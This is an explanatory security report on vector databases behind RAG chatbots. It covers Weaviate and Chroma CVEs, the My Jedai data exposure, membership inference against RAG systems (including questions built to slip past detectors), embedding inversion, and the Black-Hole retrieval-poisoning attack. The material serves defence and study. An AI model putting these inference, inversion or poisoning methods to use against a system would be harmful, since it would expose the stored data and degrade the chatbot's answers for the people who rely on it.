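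Weaviate made a comparable mistake in its backups. *Weaviate security release* (Andreou, 2025) describes CVE-2025-67818, a flaw with a severity of 7.2. The restore function trusted the file names in a backup, so a name could place data outside the folder meant for the restored data. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-67818 Detail*, a person with permission to insert data could prepare such a name. The damage happened when someone later restored the backup, possibly an administrator recovering from another problem.

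Andreou also describes CVE-2025-67819, which affected the transfer of shards, the pieces of a collection that Weaviate spreads across several machines. One machine asks another for a file by name, and Weaviate did not check that the file belonged to the shard, so a caller could read any file that the Weaviate process could. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67819* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw at 4.9. The lower score is reasonable because the transfer function is off by default, and the attacker had to reach an internal service while Weaviate had paused changes to the shard's files.

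Weaviate fixed both flaws in November 2025, in version 1.33.4 and in updates to three older series. It installed the updates for customers of its hosted service, but people who run their own servers have to install them themselves. For those who couldn't update at once, Andreou suggested disabling the backup modules and the shard transfer function. Some may not have been able to disable shard transfers, because the flaw was already present in version 1.30 and, according to Weaviate's settings reference, the switch was only added in 1.32.

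More recent flaws have affected Weaviate's permission checks directly. In CVE-2026-59093, published in July 2026, Weaviate did not properly check permissions when roles were assigned, so a user could gain more rights than intended. Version 1.38.0 fixed the flaw.

Another flaw, CVE-2026-11500, arose when an operator listed the same key for two users. Weaviate identifies callers only by their key, so if a read-only user and an administrator share one, it cannot reliably distinguish their requests. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11500* (2026) describes the flaw as difficult to exploit and lists versions up to 1.37.7 as affected. The fix, first included in a test release of 1.38.0, makes Weaviate refuse duplicate keys. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-11500* advises operators who can't update yet to check the list for duplicates and give every user a different key.

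## The My Jedai leak: what metadata reveals about source documents

In spring 2025, anyone on the internet could read survey answers from 571 people who make designs for Canva, an Australian design company, because My Jedai, a Russian chatbot company, had left its Chroma database open. My Jedai lets customers build a chatbot without technical knowledge. A customer describes the bot's role, uploads files or supplies web addresses, and chooses the channels where it will answer. According to UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025), the main account of the case, My Jedai is a microenterprise, a Russian category for businesses with fewer than 15 employees, and its server had an internet address in Estonia.

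### How UpGuard found the personal data

The database held 341 collections, ranging from 161 bytes to 104 megabytes. Most of the text was in Russian and stored as character codes, so the researchers had to decode and translate it. Their first random samples contained mystical teachings and technical support. They then searched for "gmail.com" as a quick check for personal information, and one collection stood out because it was almost entirely in English and concerned identifiable people.

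That collection contained 13 megabytes of text in about 77,000 rows. Each response began with an email address and a country or region, followed by answers to 51 questions about the Canva Creators program, on subjects such as royalties and the size of the designer's company. The answers that could be dated came from around May 2024. To check that the data was real, UpGuard used the email addresses to find working designers whose names or companies matched.

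Someone who opened 20 of the 341 collections at random would have had about a 6% chance of finding the survey. An attacker can find it at once with a text search. The answers would also make fraud easier. A criminal could pose as Canva and offer better terms to a designer who had complained about royalties. The designers had already shown that they would fill in a form from Canva.

UpGuard notified My Jedai on May 1, 2025. My Jedai replied the next day that it had secured the database, and UpGuard confirmed that it could no longer reach the database. UpGuard published the case on June 9 but did not say how long the database had been open.

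*Limited Canva Creator Data Exposed Via AI Chatbot Database* quotes Canva's statement to the reporter Waqas that a file "was uploaded to a third-party website". Canva did not say who uploaded it. It said the data was not connected to Canva accounts, and that it had contacted the designers and was notifying regulators where the law required it. It also said that site logs showed no access by others. This is reassuring only if the logs recorded every read request while the database was open, and Canva did not say what they covered.

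Canva also pointed out that the researcher had used specialist tools and that popular search engines had not indexed the data. But anyone can use Shodan, and exposed Chroma servers show up there.

### What came from the metadata and what came from the text

The metadata in My Jedai's collections included a source field, which recorded the file or web address that a passage came from. UpGuard could therefore see what had gone into each chatbot, and could tell which documents customers had uploaded and which came from public web pages. A thief could use the same field to skip the public pages and start with the uploads.

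The most sensitive details, however, were in the text. The survey responses included the designers' email addresses and countries. Other collections contained support chats from Russian technology companies, which someone had copied into text files. The chats included links to development servers, file-sharing servers and Google Drive documents. Some of the Drive documents were open to anyone with the link, so a reader of the database could also open files that were not stored in it.

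The chats also included the sender's name and the time of each message. These were probably separate fields in the original chat software, but they became part of the passage's text once someone pasted the conversation into a file, so deleting the database's metadata would not have removed them. One display name contained a nickname that led UpGuard to the person's YouTube channel.

Secrets in a document can do more damage than the rest of its text. In the database of support tickets that Orca Security found, customers had sent the support team their passwords so that it could investigate problems. The company indexed the tickets without removing the passwords, and Orca's researchers used them to log in to the customers' accounts on other companies' platforms. Orca did not name the company or say how many accounts it had entered.

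The customers in that case may never have heard of the vector database. *SoK* describes how people put sensitive information into documents without realizing that someone will later index them for a chatbot. A support ticket is a typical example, since the customer expects one technician to read it. The company needed to remove passwords from the tickets before indexing them, because hiding each ticket's author and date would not have protected the accounts. After the leak, the customers needed to change their passwords.

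### Ten records without their text

File names were central to a dispute over Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey. In March 2026, the security company CodeWall reported in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that it had reached a list of 728,000 files, and judged that "the filenames alone were sensitive". It also reported access to 3.68 million document passages, with storage paths and other file metadata.

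The Financial Times, in *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, cited a person close to the firm who said the files were stored separately and "never at risk". McKinsey said its investigation had found no evidence that anyone had accessed confidential client information. Both sides could be right about the original files, but separate storage does not protect the names or the passages, which are copies of the files' text. CodeWall didn't publish the names, so outsiders can't judge how sensitive they were.

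An invented example shows how much such a list can reveal. Suppose that someone has copied ten records from Brenna Pumps's database, and that the firm had removed every passage and vector beforehand:

| File path | Author | Last changed in 2026 | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| /service/incidents/calder-dairy-seal-failure.pdf | M. Lindqvist | March 19 | None |
| /engineering/tests/s40-seal-batch-7.xlsx | M. Lindqvist | March 30 | Kestrel |
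| /legal/suppliers/s40-claim-letter-draft.docx | R. Amari | April 14 | Kestrel |
| /service/recall/s40-customers-affected.xlsx | P. Novak | April 22 | Kestrel |
| /press/s40-statement-not-sent.docx | T. Brandt | April 24 | Kestrel |
| /finance/board/q2-kestrel-cost-estimate.pptx | A. Sorel | June 29 | Kestrel |
| /sales/contracts/2027/calder-dairy-renewal-draft.docx | J. Okafor | September 8 | Renewals |
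| /finance/heron/data-room-index.xlsx | A. Sorel | September 15 | Heron |
| /hr/heron/staff-transfer-questions.docx | D. Whitlock | September 21 | Heron |
| /hr/cases/m-lindqvist-complaint.pdf | D. Whitlock | September 25 | None |

A seal failed at Calder Dairy in March, and within two weeks the same employee had tested a batch of S40 seals. The firm then drafted a claim against its supplier, listed the affected customers, wrote a press statement and prepared a cost estimate for its board. "Kestrel" is evidently a code name for a faulty seal. The firm considered a recall and probably hadn't announced the problem by late April.

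"Heron" looks like a sale of all or part of the company. A data room is a set of documents that a seller prepares for possible buyers, and the staff questions are about a transfer. A competitor could use this to unsettle Brenna's customers, starting with Calder Dairy, whose contract is up for renewal after a failure. The competitor would not know about the 12% discount, because it appeared only in the text.

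Other inferences are much weaker. Lindqvist worked on the seal failure, and six months later there is a complaint with that name on it. This doesn't show that the firm punished someone for reporting a fault, because the complaint could be by or about Lindqvist and could concern something else entirely. Publishing that story based on a file name could harm a real person.

A full copy of the metadata would reveal more than these ten rows do. The database stores one record per passage, so the number of records with the same path roughly indicates a document's length. If customer numbers run in order, the highest one suggests how many customers the firm has had.

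### How applications pass metadata on

Even if a database requires a key, the application in front of it may send users' browsers more metadata than the page displays. Developers can easily cause this by accident when they fetch whole records to show citations, especially if the database returns most of the payload by default, as Weaviate's cursor does.

The best documented case concerns GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT whose builders can upload up to 20 files for the chatbot to consult. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen et al., 2025) examined descriptions of 651,022 GPTs collected in July 2024. About 155,000 of them had files. When someone searched OpenAI's store, the server sent the browser each file's identifier and type, although the page displayed neither.

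The researchers then recorded the messages between the browser and the server during conversations with 1,466 GPTs. The first message in a conversation also contained the files' titles and sizes. When a GPT searched its files, later messages often contained their full text, exposing about 55% of the files in the GPTs they tested.

A file's title can disclose more than its subject. Many builders had uploaded pictures made with OpenAI's image generator, whose default file names include the time and the prompt the person typed.

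Earlier researchers had asked chatbots to list their files, which is less reliable. Shen and colleagues checked such lists against the recorded messages sent to the browser and found the lists 84% accurate for GPTs that could run code and 65% accurate for the others. Some chatbots left out files or invented them. The messages did not have this problem because they came straight from OpenAI's systems.

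Shen and colleagues traced the leak to a design that sent fields to the browser and relied on the browser to hide them. They recommended filtering on the server instead, and advised builders to give files random names in the meantime. OpenAI acknowledged their report, but the paper doesn't mention a fix.

Filters can also reveal metadata that the application never returns. If Brenna's chatbot fills a project menu from the whole collection, a trainee will see "Heron" without opening a document. A search limited to Calder Dairy's customer number may return "you don't have access" when documents exist and "no results" when there are none. The trainee can then learn which customers have restricted files by trying one number after another.

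Identical wording does not always solve this. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) studies databases that run a user's query on all the data and remove forbidden results afterwards. In PostgreSQL, such a query can take measurably longer if it matched a hidden row. In the text-search systems Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, the scores of permitted documents can depend on words in hidden ones.

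A user who can filter by range can find a hidden five-digit customer number by checking whether it lies in the lower half of the range, then halving the remaining range with each further check. Because 2^17 is 131,072, 17 checks are enough for 100,000 possible numbers, although each may need several measurements to be reliable. Espiritu and Cash combined such queries to recover entire hidden rows.

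The tests did not cover dedicated vector databases, and they assumed an attacker who has an account and can choose the filters. A chatbot that accepts only questions gives a user much less control. Applying the access rule before the user's filter is safest, but it can be slow because it often means reading the entire table. PostgreSQL therefore allows the other order for certain queries.

### Testing whether a document is in the store

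Even if an application returns no metadata, an outsider who has a copy of a document can sometimes find out whether the application's RAG system can retrieve it. This is called membership inference. Suppose a journalist has received an unsigned report about S40 seals. If Brenna's chatbot can answer detailed questions about the report, the report is probably a real company document. For a medical chatbot, a match could confirm that a clinic holds a particular patient's record.

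Early attempts often asked the chatbot directly whether a text was in its context, and filters for suspicious prompts catch most of these. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model write 30 natural questions that only someone with the document should be able to answer, then compared the chatbot's answers with the correct ones. This cost less than two cents per document. The two detectors they tried flagged at most 5% of the questions.

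In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of questions to five by asking for explanations instead of "yes" or "no". A second, smaller model checks whether any statement in an answer follows from the document. An answer earns a point if at least one statement does and loses a point if the chatbot says it doesn't know. The final score is the average, so four supported answers and one "I don't know" give (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The attacker compares the score with a threshold set using documents whose status is known.

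The researchers tested the method on three public collections of medical and scientific texts. They put 1,000 documents from each collection into the RAG system and left 1,000 out. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen document in the system scores higher than one outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. AUC ranged from 0.757 to 0.991, depending on the collection and the language model. When they asked the same questions with retrieval turned off, it fell to about 0.5, so the language model could not have been answering from its own knowledge or from hints in the questions.

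These figures can overstate the method's usefulness. In the best test, it identified 90.6% of the stored documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. An attacker who tested 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the system, would get about 91 correct matches and 99 false ones. The method works much better for someone like the journalist, who has one document and good reason to suspect it is in the system. If the chance of that was 50% before the test, a match raises it to about 99%.

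*DCMI* (2025) instead compares the system's response to a document with its response to a slightly altered copy. *E-MIA* (2026) uses exam-style questions and points out that a system can reveal a document's presence without repeating any of it. All of these methods need a document to test, so unlike leaked metadata, they can't list unknown files.

It is hard to prevent membership inference without making the chatbot less useful. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposed detecting questions unusually close to a single stored document and hiding that document. The paper reported that this stopped several attacks while keeping the system useful. But when Nguyen and colleagues tested the detector against their own method, it wrongly flagged up to 88% of harmless questions. A salesperson's question about Calder Dairy's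 discount resembles an attack because it also depends on one particular document.

*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) suggests using differential privacy, which adds randomness to retrieval to mathematically guarantee that the results are statistically almost the same with or without any one document. This suits questions that many documents can answer, such as the usual symptoms of a disease, but it can't work well for the discount, because a system that behaves almost the same without the contract can't reliably say what is in it.

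For an internal chatbot, access control is therefore more practical. If the trainee's searches never include the restricted contract, the answers are the same whether or not the contract exists. This doesn't work for a public chatbot, because anyone may ask about anything it can retrieve, so its operator should leave out any document whose existence is secret.

### Why the metadata is there and how to limit it

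A RAG system needs some metadata, so its operators can't simply stop storing it. A chatbot needs a title or address to tell readers where an answer comes from, and dates to choose this year's price list over last year's. The access group in each record allows the database to keep a restricted contract out of a trainee's results.

Some evidence suggests that good metadata makes access control safer. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared two ways of separating tenants in a simulation of 1,000 queries. Two queries (0.2%) leaked data when application code filtered the results, and none did when PostgreSQL applied the access rule to its own rows. The simulation deliberately included bugs in the application's filter, so the 0.2% depends on how many were included. The comparison still supports enforcing the rule in the database, where application code can't skip it.

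A survey of such defenses, *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), adds that they depend on clean metadata. An operator who deleted the access groups to protect privacy could therefore cause more leaks. The survey also cites a system that used AI to filter passages by the user's role and was right 85% of the time. A simple fixed filter did better on a measure that combines missed and mistaken decisions.

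The operator can instead limit who receives each field. The application should return only a fixed list of fields, so that it omits new fields unless someone adds them to the list. The language model should also receive only the listed fields, because it may repeat a customer number in its answer.

The operator can also move descriptive fields out of the vector database. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a separately secured table that links vectors to their source documents. Brenna Pumps could divide the Calder Dairy record like this:

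| Information | Where the firm keeps it | What the user's browser receives |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the passage | Vector database | The answer based on it |
| Random document number | Vector database | Nothing |
| Access group, as a code | Vector database | Nothing |
| Title | Separate document database | The title, after an access check |
| File path, author and customer number | Separate document database | Nothing |

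When a salesperson asks about the discount, the application checks their identity and searches only the permitted groups. The vector database returns the passage and a document number. The application then checks the document database for this person's permission to see the document, and retrieves the title only if they have it.

Someone who copied the vector database would get the passages and a set of meaningless document numbers. The numbers hide the names in the table of ten records, but not anything in the passages, and the Calder Dairy passage includes the customer's name. The numbers should be random, because if the firm computed them from the file paths with a public formula, a thief could guess a path, run the formula and check whether the result was in the database.

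Hard-to-guess identifiers do not replace an access check, because they can leak. OpenAI's store, for example, sent such identifiers to every visitor's browser. VulnCheck's *Chatbot UI Cross-User Private File Content Disclosure via Retrieval API* describes a flaw, with a severity of 7.1, in the chat application Chatbot UI. Any logged-in user who supplied the identifier of someone else's file could read its contents, because the application never checked who owned it. Rapid7 describes a similar weakness in Deloitte's AI Assist for Customer. Until March 25, 2026, a caller who knew certain additional parameters could read from its document store or add to it without logging in.

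The check also has to cover every path to the data. In Open WebUI, another chat application, requests could reach the vector database through five code paths. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44560* (2026) records that three of them, including the default way of searching a file, had no authorization check. Developers can avoid such gaps by making every path use one function that checks permissions before querying the database.

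## What exported vectors give away without the text

If Brenna Pumps kept its passages and file names in another system, its vector database would hold only vectors, which are lists of numbers, and random record numbers. An attacker who exported it would learn much less than from a database with readable text, but might still recover some of the original text. In experiments since 2023, researchers have recovered many short passages word for word from their vectors, and some names and places from the vectors of longer passages.

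### From a vector back to text

Embedding inversion means recovering a text from its embedding. No formula reverses an embedding model, but anyone who can use the model can check a guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the stolen vector. If their cosine similarity is exactly 1, the guess is almost certainly the original text. Trying every possible sentence would take far too long, so an attacker needs a way to improve on wrong guesses.

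Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained two language models to recover text from its vector. The first takes the vector and generates an initial guess at the text. The program embeds this guess, then gives the second model the guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors. The second model generates a corrected text, and the program repeats the cycle for up to 50 rounds.

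In one example, the target was a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong birth date and town, and its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. The second guess corrected the year, and the third corrected the day and the town. The fourth added a missing comma and matched the target exactly.

The method exactly recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages that were 32 tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word, and the Calder Dairy passage is roughly that length. The initial guesses on their own never matched a passage exactly. The method also recovered 89% of full names from the openings of hospital notes, in which invented names had replaced the real ones.

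Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the Wikipedia test with the published models and got 94%. They also embedded leaked passwords individually with an older OpenAI model, ada-002, and recovered 36% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones. A password inside a support ticket would probably be harder to recover, because the vector would also represent the rest of the ticket.

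### Longer passages and newer models

A vector has the same number of entries whether it represents ten words or 300, so longer passages lose more detail. Morris and colleagues recovered 61% of passages exactly from ada-002 vectors when the passages were about 32 tokens long, but only 8% at about 81 tokens. Reconstructions of the longer passages still scored 84 out of 100 for having the right words, so even inexact ones disclosed a lot. The researchers did not test passages longer than 128 tokens, although many applications store them.

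*Rep2Text* (2025) reconstructed text from a language model's internal vectors instead of stored embeddings, so its results offer a hint about what exported embeddings of longer texts might reveal. The overlap in wording with the original fell from 0.46 for 16 tokens to 0.30 for 128 and 256 tokens, but the reconstructions mostly kept the topic.

An attacker also needs an inversion model that suits the length of the text. Seputis and colleagues used a model trained on passages of up to 128 tokens to reconstruct 32-token passages from their vectors, and it recovered 5% of them exactly. The original researchers recovered 61% with a model trained for 32-token passages.

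The method also works on newer commercial embedding models. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested it on 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. These are the shares they recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
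| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, the open model in the Wikipedia test | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The rates are lower than 92% partly because the researchers allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one candidate text at a time. The health figures are weak evidence about medical records because the texts were requests to a chatbot. Many of these requests may have followed patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which makes them easier to guess. Short pieces of program code were the hardest to recover.

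Training the two inversion models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. An attacker has to do this only once per embedding model, and can then use the trained inversion models on any store that contains that embedding model's vectors.

### Vectors from an unfamiliar model

All of these tests assumed that the attacker knew the embedding model and could use it. This is often realistic because many companies use the same few models. The number of dimensions in a vector helps identify the model, since text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 by default and mistral-embed produces 1,024. If the operator stores the model's name in the payload, the attacker can read it there.

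Newer methods need less preparation. *ALGEN* (2025) trains a text generator for the attacker's own embedding model, then fits a linear map from the victim's vectors to that model's vectors. With one leaked sample, it scored about 10 out of 100 on Rouge-L, which measures matching word order. With more samples, it scored above 41 on OpenAI's embeddings, meaning it partially reconstructed the text. Zero2Text, described in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), needs no leaked samples. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker embeds them with the victim's model to improve the map during the attack.

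*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that removes the need for access to the victim's model by translating vectors from an unknown model into those of a known one. This is possible because different models arrange meanings in similar patterns, even when the numbers look unrelated. The translator is trained to produce vectors that a second network, trained alongside it, misclassifies as genuine. It is also trained to preserve the similarities between texts and to bring a vector translated there and back close to where it started.

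For 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the pair of models, the translated vector was closer to the correct text's genuine vector than to any of 8,191 others. The range for medical records was 1% to 100%, with the highest rates between closely related models.

They then ran an existing inversion method on the translated vectors of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that the output disclosed some information from 80% of the emails. The wording was poor, and a notice that an expense report was ready for approval became a garbled phrase about an "upcoming expense statement". An attacker could use such output to sort stolen records by subject, but not to quote them.

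The translator also needs many vectors. With 50,000 from the unknown model, it found the correct match 81% of the time, but with 10,000 it did so only 1% of the time. Brenna's 40,000 passages would fall between the two. The researchers also trained it on texts from the same Wikipedia-based collection for both models, and a thief who stole vectors of pump manuals wouldn't have that advantage. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the neural networks with linear transformations, which should reduce the computation needed.

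### What protection costs in search quality

The simplest protection is to add a small random number to every entry of a vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues measured the effect on GTR-base. In the table, the reconstruction score (BLEU, from 0 to 100) reflects how many word sequences match the original, and search quality (nDCG, from 0 to 1) is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top:

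| Noise level | Reconstruction score | Search quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 0.302 |
| 0.001 | 72.3 | 0.302 |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

A noise level of 0.01 looks ideal but leaves little room for error. It moves a vector of length 1 with 768 entries by about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28, so the direction stays roughly the same. At 0.1 the shift is 2.8, almost three times the vector's length, and search stops working.

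The attacker in this test had trained only on vectors without noise, and the researchers acknowledged that training on noisy vectors might improve the attack. Adding enough noise for a mathematical guarantee against all attackers reduces search quality far more. In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) added enough noise to meet a strict standard of differential privacy, and search quality fell to 0.011 or less. At the few settings that preserved search quality, an attacker could still match at least 99.5% of the noisy vectors to their originals.

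Reducing the vectors' precision is a cheaper defense and saves storage. Seputis and colleagues rounded each entry to one of 256 values. In a collection of arguments, this cut the reconstruction score from 59.1 to 19.0 and left search quality unchanged at 0.281. For short questions from the website Quora, the score fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. An attacker could probably recover more by training on rounded vectors, and rounding offers no protection if the database also keeps the original vectors.

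Other methods transform all the vectors with a secret key. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that multiplying them by a secret number is useless, because an attacker can rescale every vector to length 1. A secret rotation looks better because it preserves every angle, so searches return the same results, and an inversion model trained on normal vectors can't recover text from the rotated ones. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a related method, distance-preserving encryption, that cut the reconstruction score from 83 to 12.

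Such scores apply to an attacker who ignores the transformation. An attacker who knows the text behind some records can embed it, compare the results with the stored vectors and calculate the transformation. For a single rotation, Kurilenko needed about half as many known pairs of text and stored vector as the vector has entries, or 384 pairs for 768 entries. Brenna's public manuals could supply the text for these pairs if the thief could tell which records it belonged to.

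In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested three published schemes that transform embeddings with a secret key while keeping at least 91% of the normal top-ten results. With 200 to 400 known pairs of original and transformed embeddings, they recovered the original embeddings well enough to reproduce 80% of those results. This test assumed that a user had obtained the pairs with the hosting provider's help, which would not normally be possible. When each access group had its own key, the groups formed separate clusters, so anyone with the stored vectors could sort them by group without any known pairs. Given the assumption behind the recovery test, a secret transformation is a useful extra obstacle but can't replace access control.

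Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In Kurilenko's tests, it never changed the top result, but it protected only the query and the scores. The stored vectors had just a secret transformation. Encrypting both the query and the stored vectors is too slow for searching a million documents. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026) reduces the work by using noise to choose candidates first. This preserves search quality but still requires much more computing, because the system must score 500 to 3,000 candidates under encryption to return three to ten documents.

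### When inversion matters

Most of the exposed databases in the surveys held text beside the vectors, so a thief had no reason to invert them. Inversion matters when the text is missing, such as when a company sends only vectors to a hosting provider or an operator has moved the text to a more secure system.

Vectors can also reveal details of deleted records, because many databases hide a deleted record from searches but leave its vector in the index file. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues deleted 500 of 5,000 records from Chroma and then extracted all 500 vectors from the file. In a separate test on 98 biographies of living people, they recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places. They also tested 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered at least one of these details from nine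 of them.

The same method recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which are full of doctors' shorthand. The attacker also needs the files themselves, such as from a stolen backup, because the query port no longer returns deleted records. As a remedy, the researchers encrypted the vectors and destroyed the key on deletion. They warned against keeping the key in an ordinary SQLite database, where traces of it can remain on disk even after it is deleted.

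Operators therefore need to restrict access to vectors, and to every backup that contains them, as strictly as they restrict access to the documents.

### The Black-Hole Attack

An export can also help someone tamper with a database. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use stored vectors to create records that appear in many unrelated searches, which it calls the Black-Hole Attack.

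A planted record can exploit an empty region in the middle of the data. Suppose the variances of all the entries in a vector add up to V. The squared distance from a typical vector to the average of the collection is about V, but the squared distance between two unrelated vectors is about 2V, because both of them vary. The average is therefore closer to a typical vector than most other records are, by a factor of about √2, or 1.4. Real documents almost never have vectors near the average, so few of them share this advantage with a record planted there.

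One central point works poorly for a collection with many topics. When the researchers added malicious records equal to 1% of the collection there, these took up about 30% of the top-ten results. They then divided the stored vectors into more than 3,000 clusters and put records at the center of each. This table shows the malicious share of the top-ten results for three public collections, again with 1% added:

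| Collection | Full export | Export of 10% | No export |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77% | 62% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 53% | 26% | 81% |
| MS MARCO | 55% | 19% | 39% |

In the no-export version, the attacker embeds public questions with the victim's model, clusters the resulting vectors, and uses the cluster centers instead. This often works better than a full export because users' questions tend to resemble one another more than they resemble the documents. It was much less effective on 4 of 14 collections, where questions and documents were very similar. Preventing bulk export therefore doesn't prevent this attack.

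The attacker needs permission to write to the database and has to supply a vector that doesn't match its text. One percent is also a lot of records (400 in Brenna's collection of 40,000, or 10,000 in a collection of a million), so an operator who monitors additions might notice them. If nobody does, the chatbot's answers can get worse. In a test with a RAG system on HotpotQA, their accuracy score fell from 51.8 to 37.0.

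Li and colleagues tested several defenses. One adjusts the vectors so that central points lose their advantage. It cut the malicious share to between 2% and 12%, but searches then returned only 59% to 77% of the correct results. Another runs searches with a sample of the stored vectors and removes records that turn up unusually often. Against the full-export attack on HotpotQA, this reduced the malicious share from 77% to 7% and kept about 96% of the correct results. Against the no-export version, it reduced the share only from 93% to 92%.

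Recomputing every vector from its text with a new model removes the planted vectors, but it takes too much computation to do often. A less demanding precaution is for the application to accept only text from its users and compute the vectors itself, so that nobody else can choose a record's vector.

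## Chroma and Milvus: authentication that can be bypassed

Chroma and Milvus both start without authentication, as Weaviate and Qdrant do, but some of their servers stayed open even after the operator turned it on. In one case, Chroma checked credentials only after it acted on the request. In others, it checked what a user was allowed to do but not whose data the user was requesting. Milvus checked credentials on its main port but offered the same functions on another port without checking them.

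### What a new server allows

By default, a Chroma server listens on port 8000 on all of the machine's network interfaces, according to Chroma's configuration guide, and it answers requests from anyone. The standard server has had no built-in authentication since version 1.0.0 (March 1, 2025), when Chroma rewrote much of the database in Rust. To require a login, the operator has to put another program in front of the server, usually a reverse proxy, which forwards only the requests it accepts.

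Earlier versions of Chroma supported passwords and tokens, though they were off by default. Instructions for setting them up are still online, and Chroma Cookbook's *Chroma-native Auth (Legacy)* now begins with a warning that these instructions will not secure version 1.0. An operator who follows an old tutorial may therefore believe a server requires a password when it accepts requests from anyone.

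An update can have the same effect. Chroma's official Docker image used to take its settings from environment variables, but version 1.0.0 moved them to a configuration file. Someone who set a password under version 0.6 and then installed the new image with the old settings would probably have lost password protection without noticing.

The Python package still contains an older server, and its login still works. The two servers have different weaknesses:

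| | Rust server | Python server |
|---|---|---|
| How operators start it | Chroma's standard start command or its official Docker images, since version 1.0.0 | Their own setup, using the Python package |
| Built-in authentication | None | Passwords or tokens, which Chroma now describes as historical |
| Can a stranger run code on it through CVE-2026-45829? | No | Yes, from version 1.0.0 |

Milvus has built-in authentication, but it is off by default, and the operator has to enable it in the configuration file. The administrator account, root, has the same default password in every installation, so the operator has to change the password too. Milvus also opens its management port, 9091, by default.

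### Chroma loaded the caller's model before checking credentials

A caller who creates a collection in Chroma can choose its embedding model. The Python server downloads the model from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can share one. Some models come with their own Python files. Hugging Face's software runs these files only if a setting permits it, but Chroma let the caller control that setting too. If the caller enabled it, whoever published the model could run any code on the server.

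Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, a report for the AI security company HiddenLayer, showed what happened when a stranger sent such a request to a server that required a login:

1. The server received a request to create a collection, with no credentials and the name of a model that the attacker controlled.
2. It downloaded and loaded the model, which ran the attacker's code.
3. It checked for credentials and found none.
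4. It rejected the request.

Chroma's authentication check worked, but it ran too late, because Chroma loaded the model while reading the request. Chroma also checked the caller's settings, but only to confirm that each was a simple value such as text, a number or a yes-or-no choice. The setting that allows a model's files to run is a yes-or-no choice, so it passed.

Lammerts (2026), in *CVE-2026-45829*, confirmed the flaw in version 1.5.9 on a test server that required a token. The server refused a harmless request without a token. It also returned an error for a request that named a malicious model, but only after the model's code had written a file to the machine. The attack looked like a failed request in the server's log.

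An attacker who runs code this way can reach everything the Chroma process can, including every tenant's stored data and any keys or passwords in the server's environment. Some of those keys may give access to cloud storage or paid AI services. The flaw therefore matters even on a server without authentication, where a stranger can already read the documents but shouldn't be able to control the machine.

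NVD's *CVE-2026-45829 Detail* (2026) lists a severity score of 10.0, which HiddenLayer assigned. NVD had not added its own score by May 19. The 10.0 seems reasonable for a vulnerable server, since the attack requires no login and no action by a user.

### Why moving the check is not enough

If Chroma checked credentials before loading the model, strangers could no longer use this route, but people with a login still could. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes a related flaw, CVE-2026-45833, with a severity of 9.4. (RCE is remote code execution, or running code on someone else's machine.) When a user changes a collection's settings, the Python server correctly checks credentials before loading the model, but a user who is only supposed to change a collection can still take over the whole server.

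Tonglet therefore also recommended removing the caller's extra settings before they reach the software that loads models. Lammerts suggested removing only the dangerous ones. As with metadata fields, a fixed list of permitted settings would be safer.

Lammerts also describes a variant that attacks other users' computers. Someone with a login saves a malicious model in the settings of a shared collection. When a colleague later uses the collection, Chroma's client library reads those settings and loads the model on the colleague's computer. Reordering the server's checks does not prevent this attack, because the client library accepts the server's settings without checking them.

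As a temporary measure, Tonglet recommended switching to the Rust server and limiting which machines can reach it. Operators need to do both because the Rust server, though not affected by CVE-2026-45829, has no login. Switching alone would still leave the database open to any machine that can reach it.

A reverse proxy that checks credentials protects either server by blocking unauthenticated requests before they reach Chroma. The operator can also block the server's connections to Hugging Face. This stops the simplest form of the attack, but the server could still load a malicious model from its own disk if the attacker had found a way to put it there.

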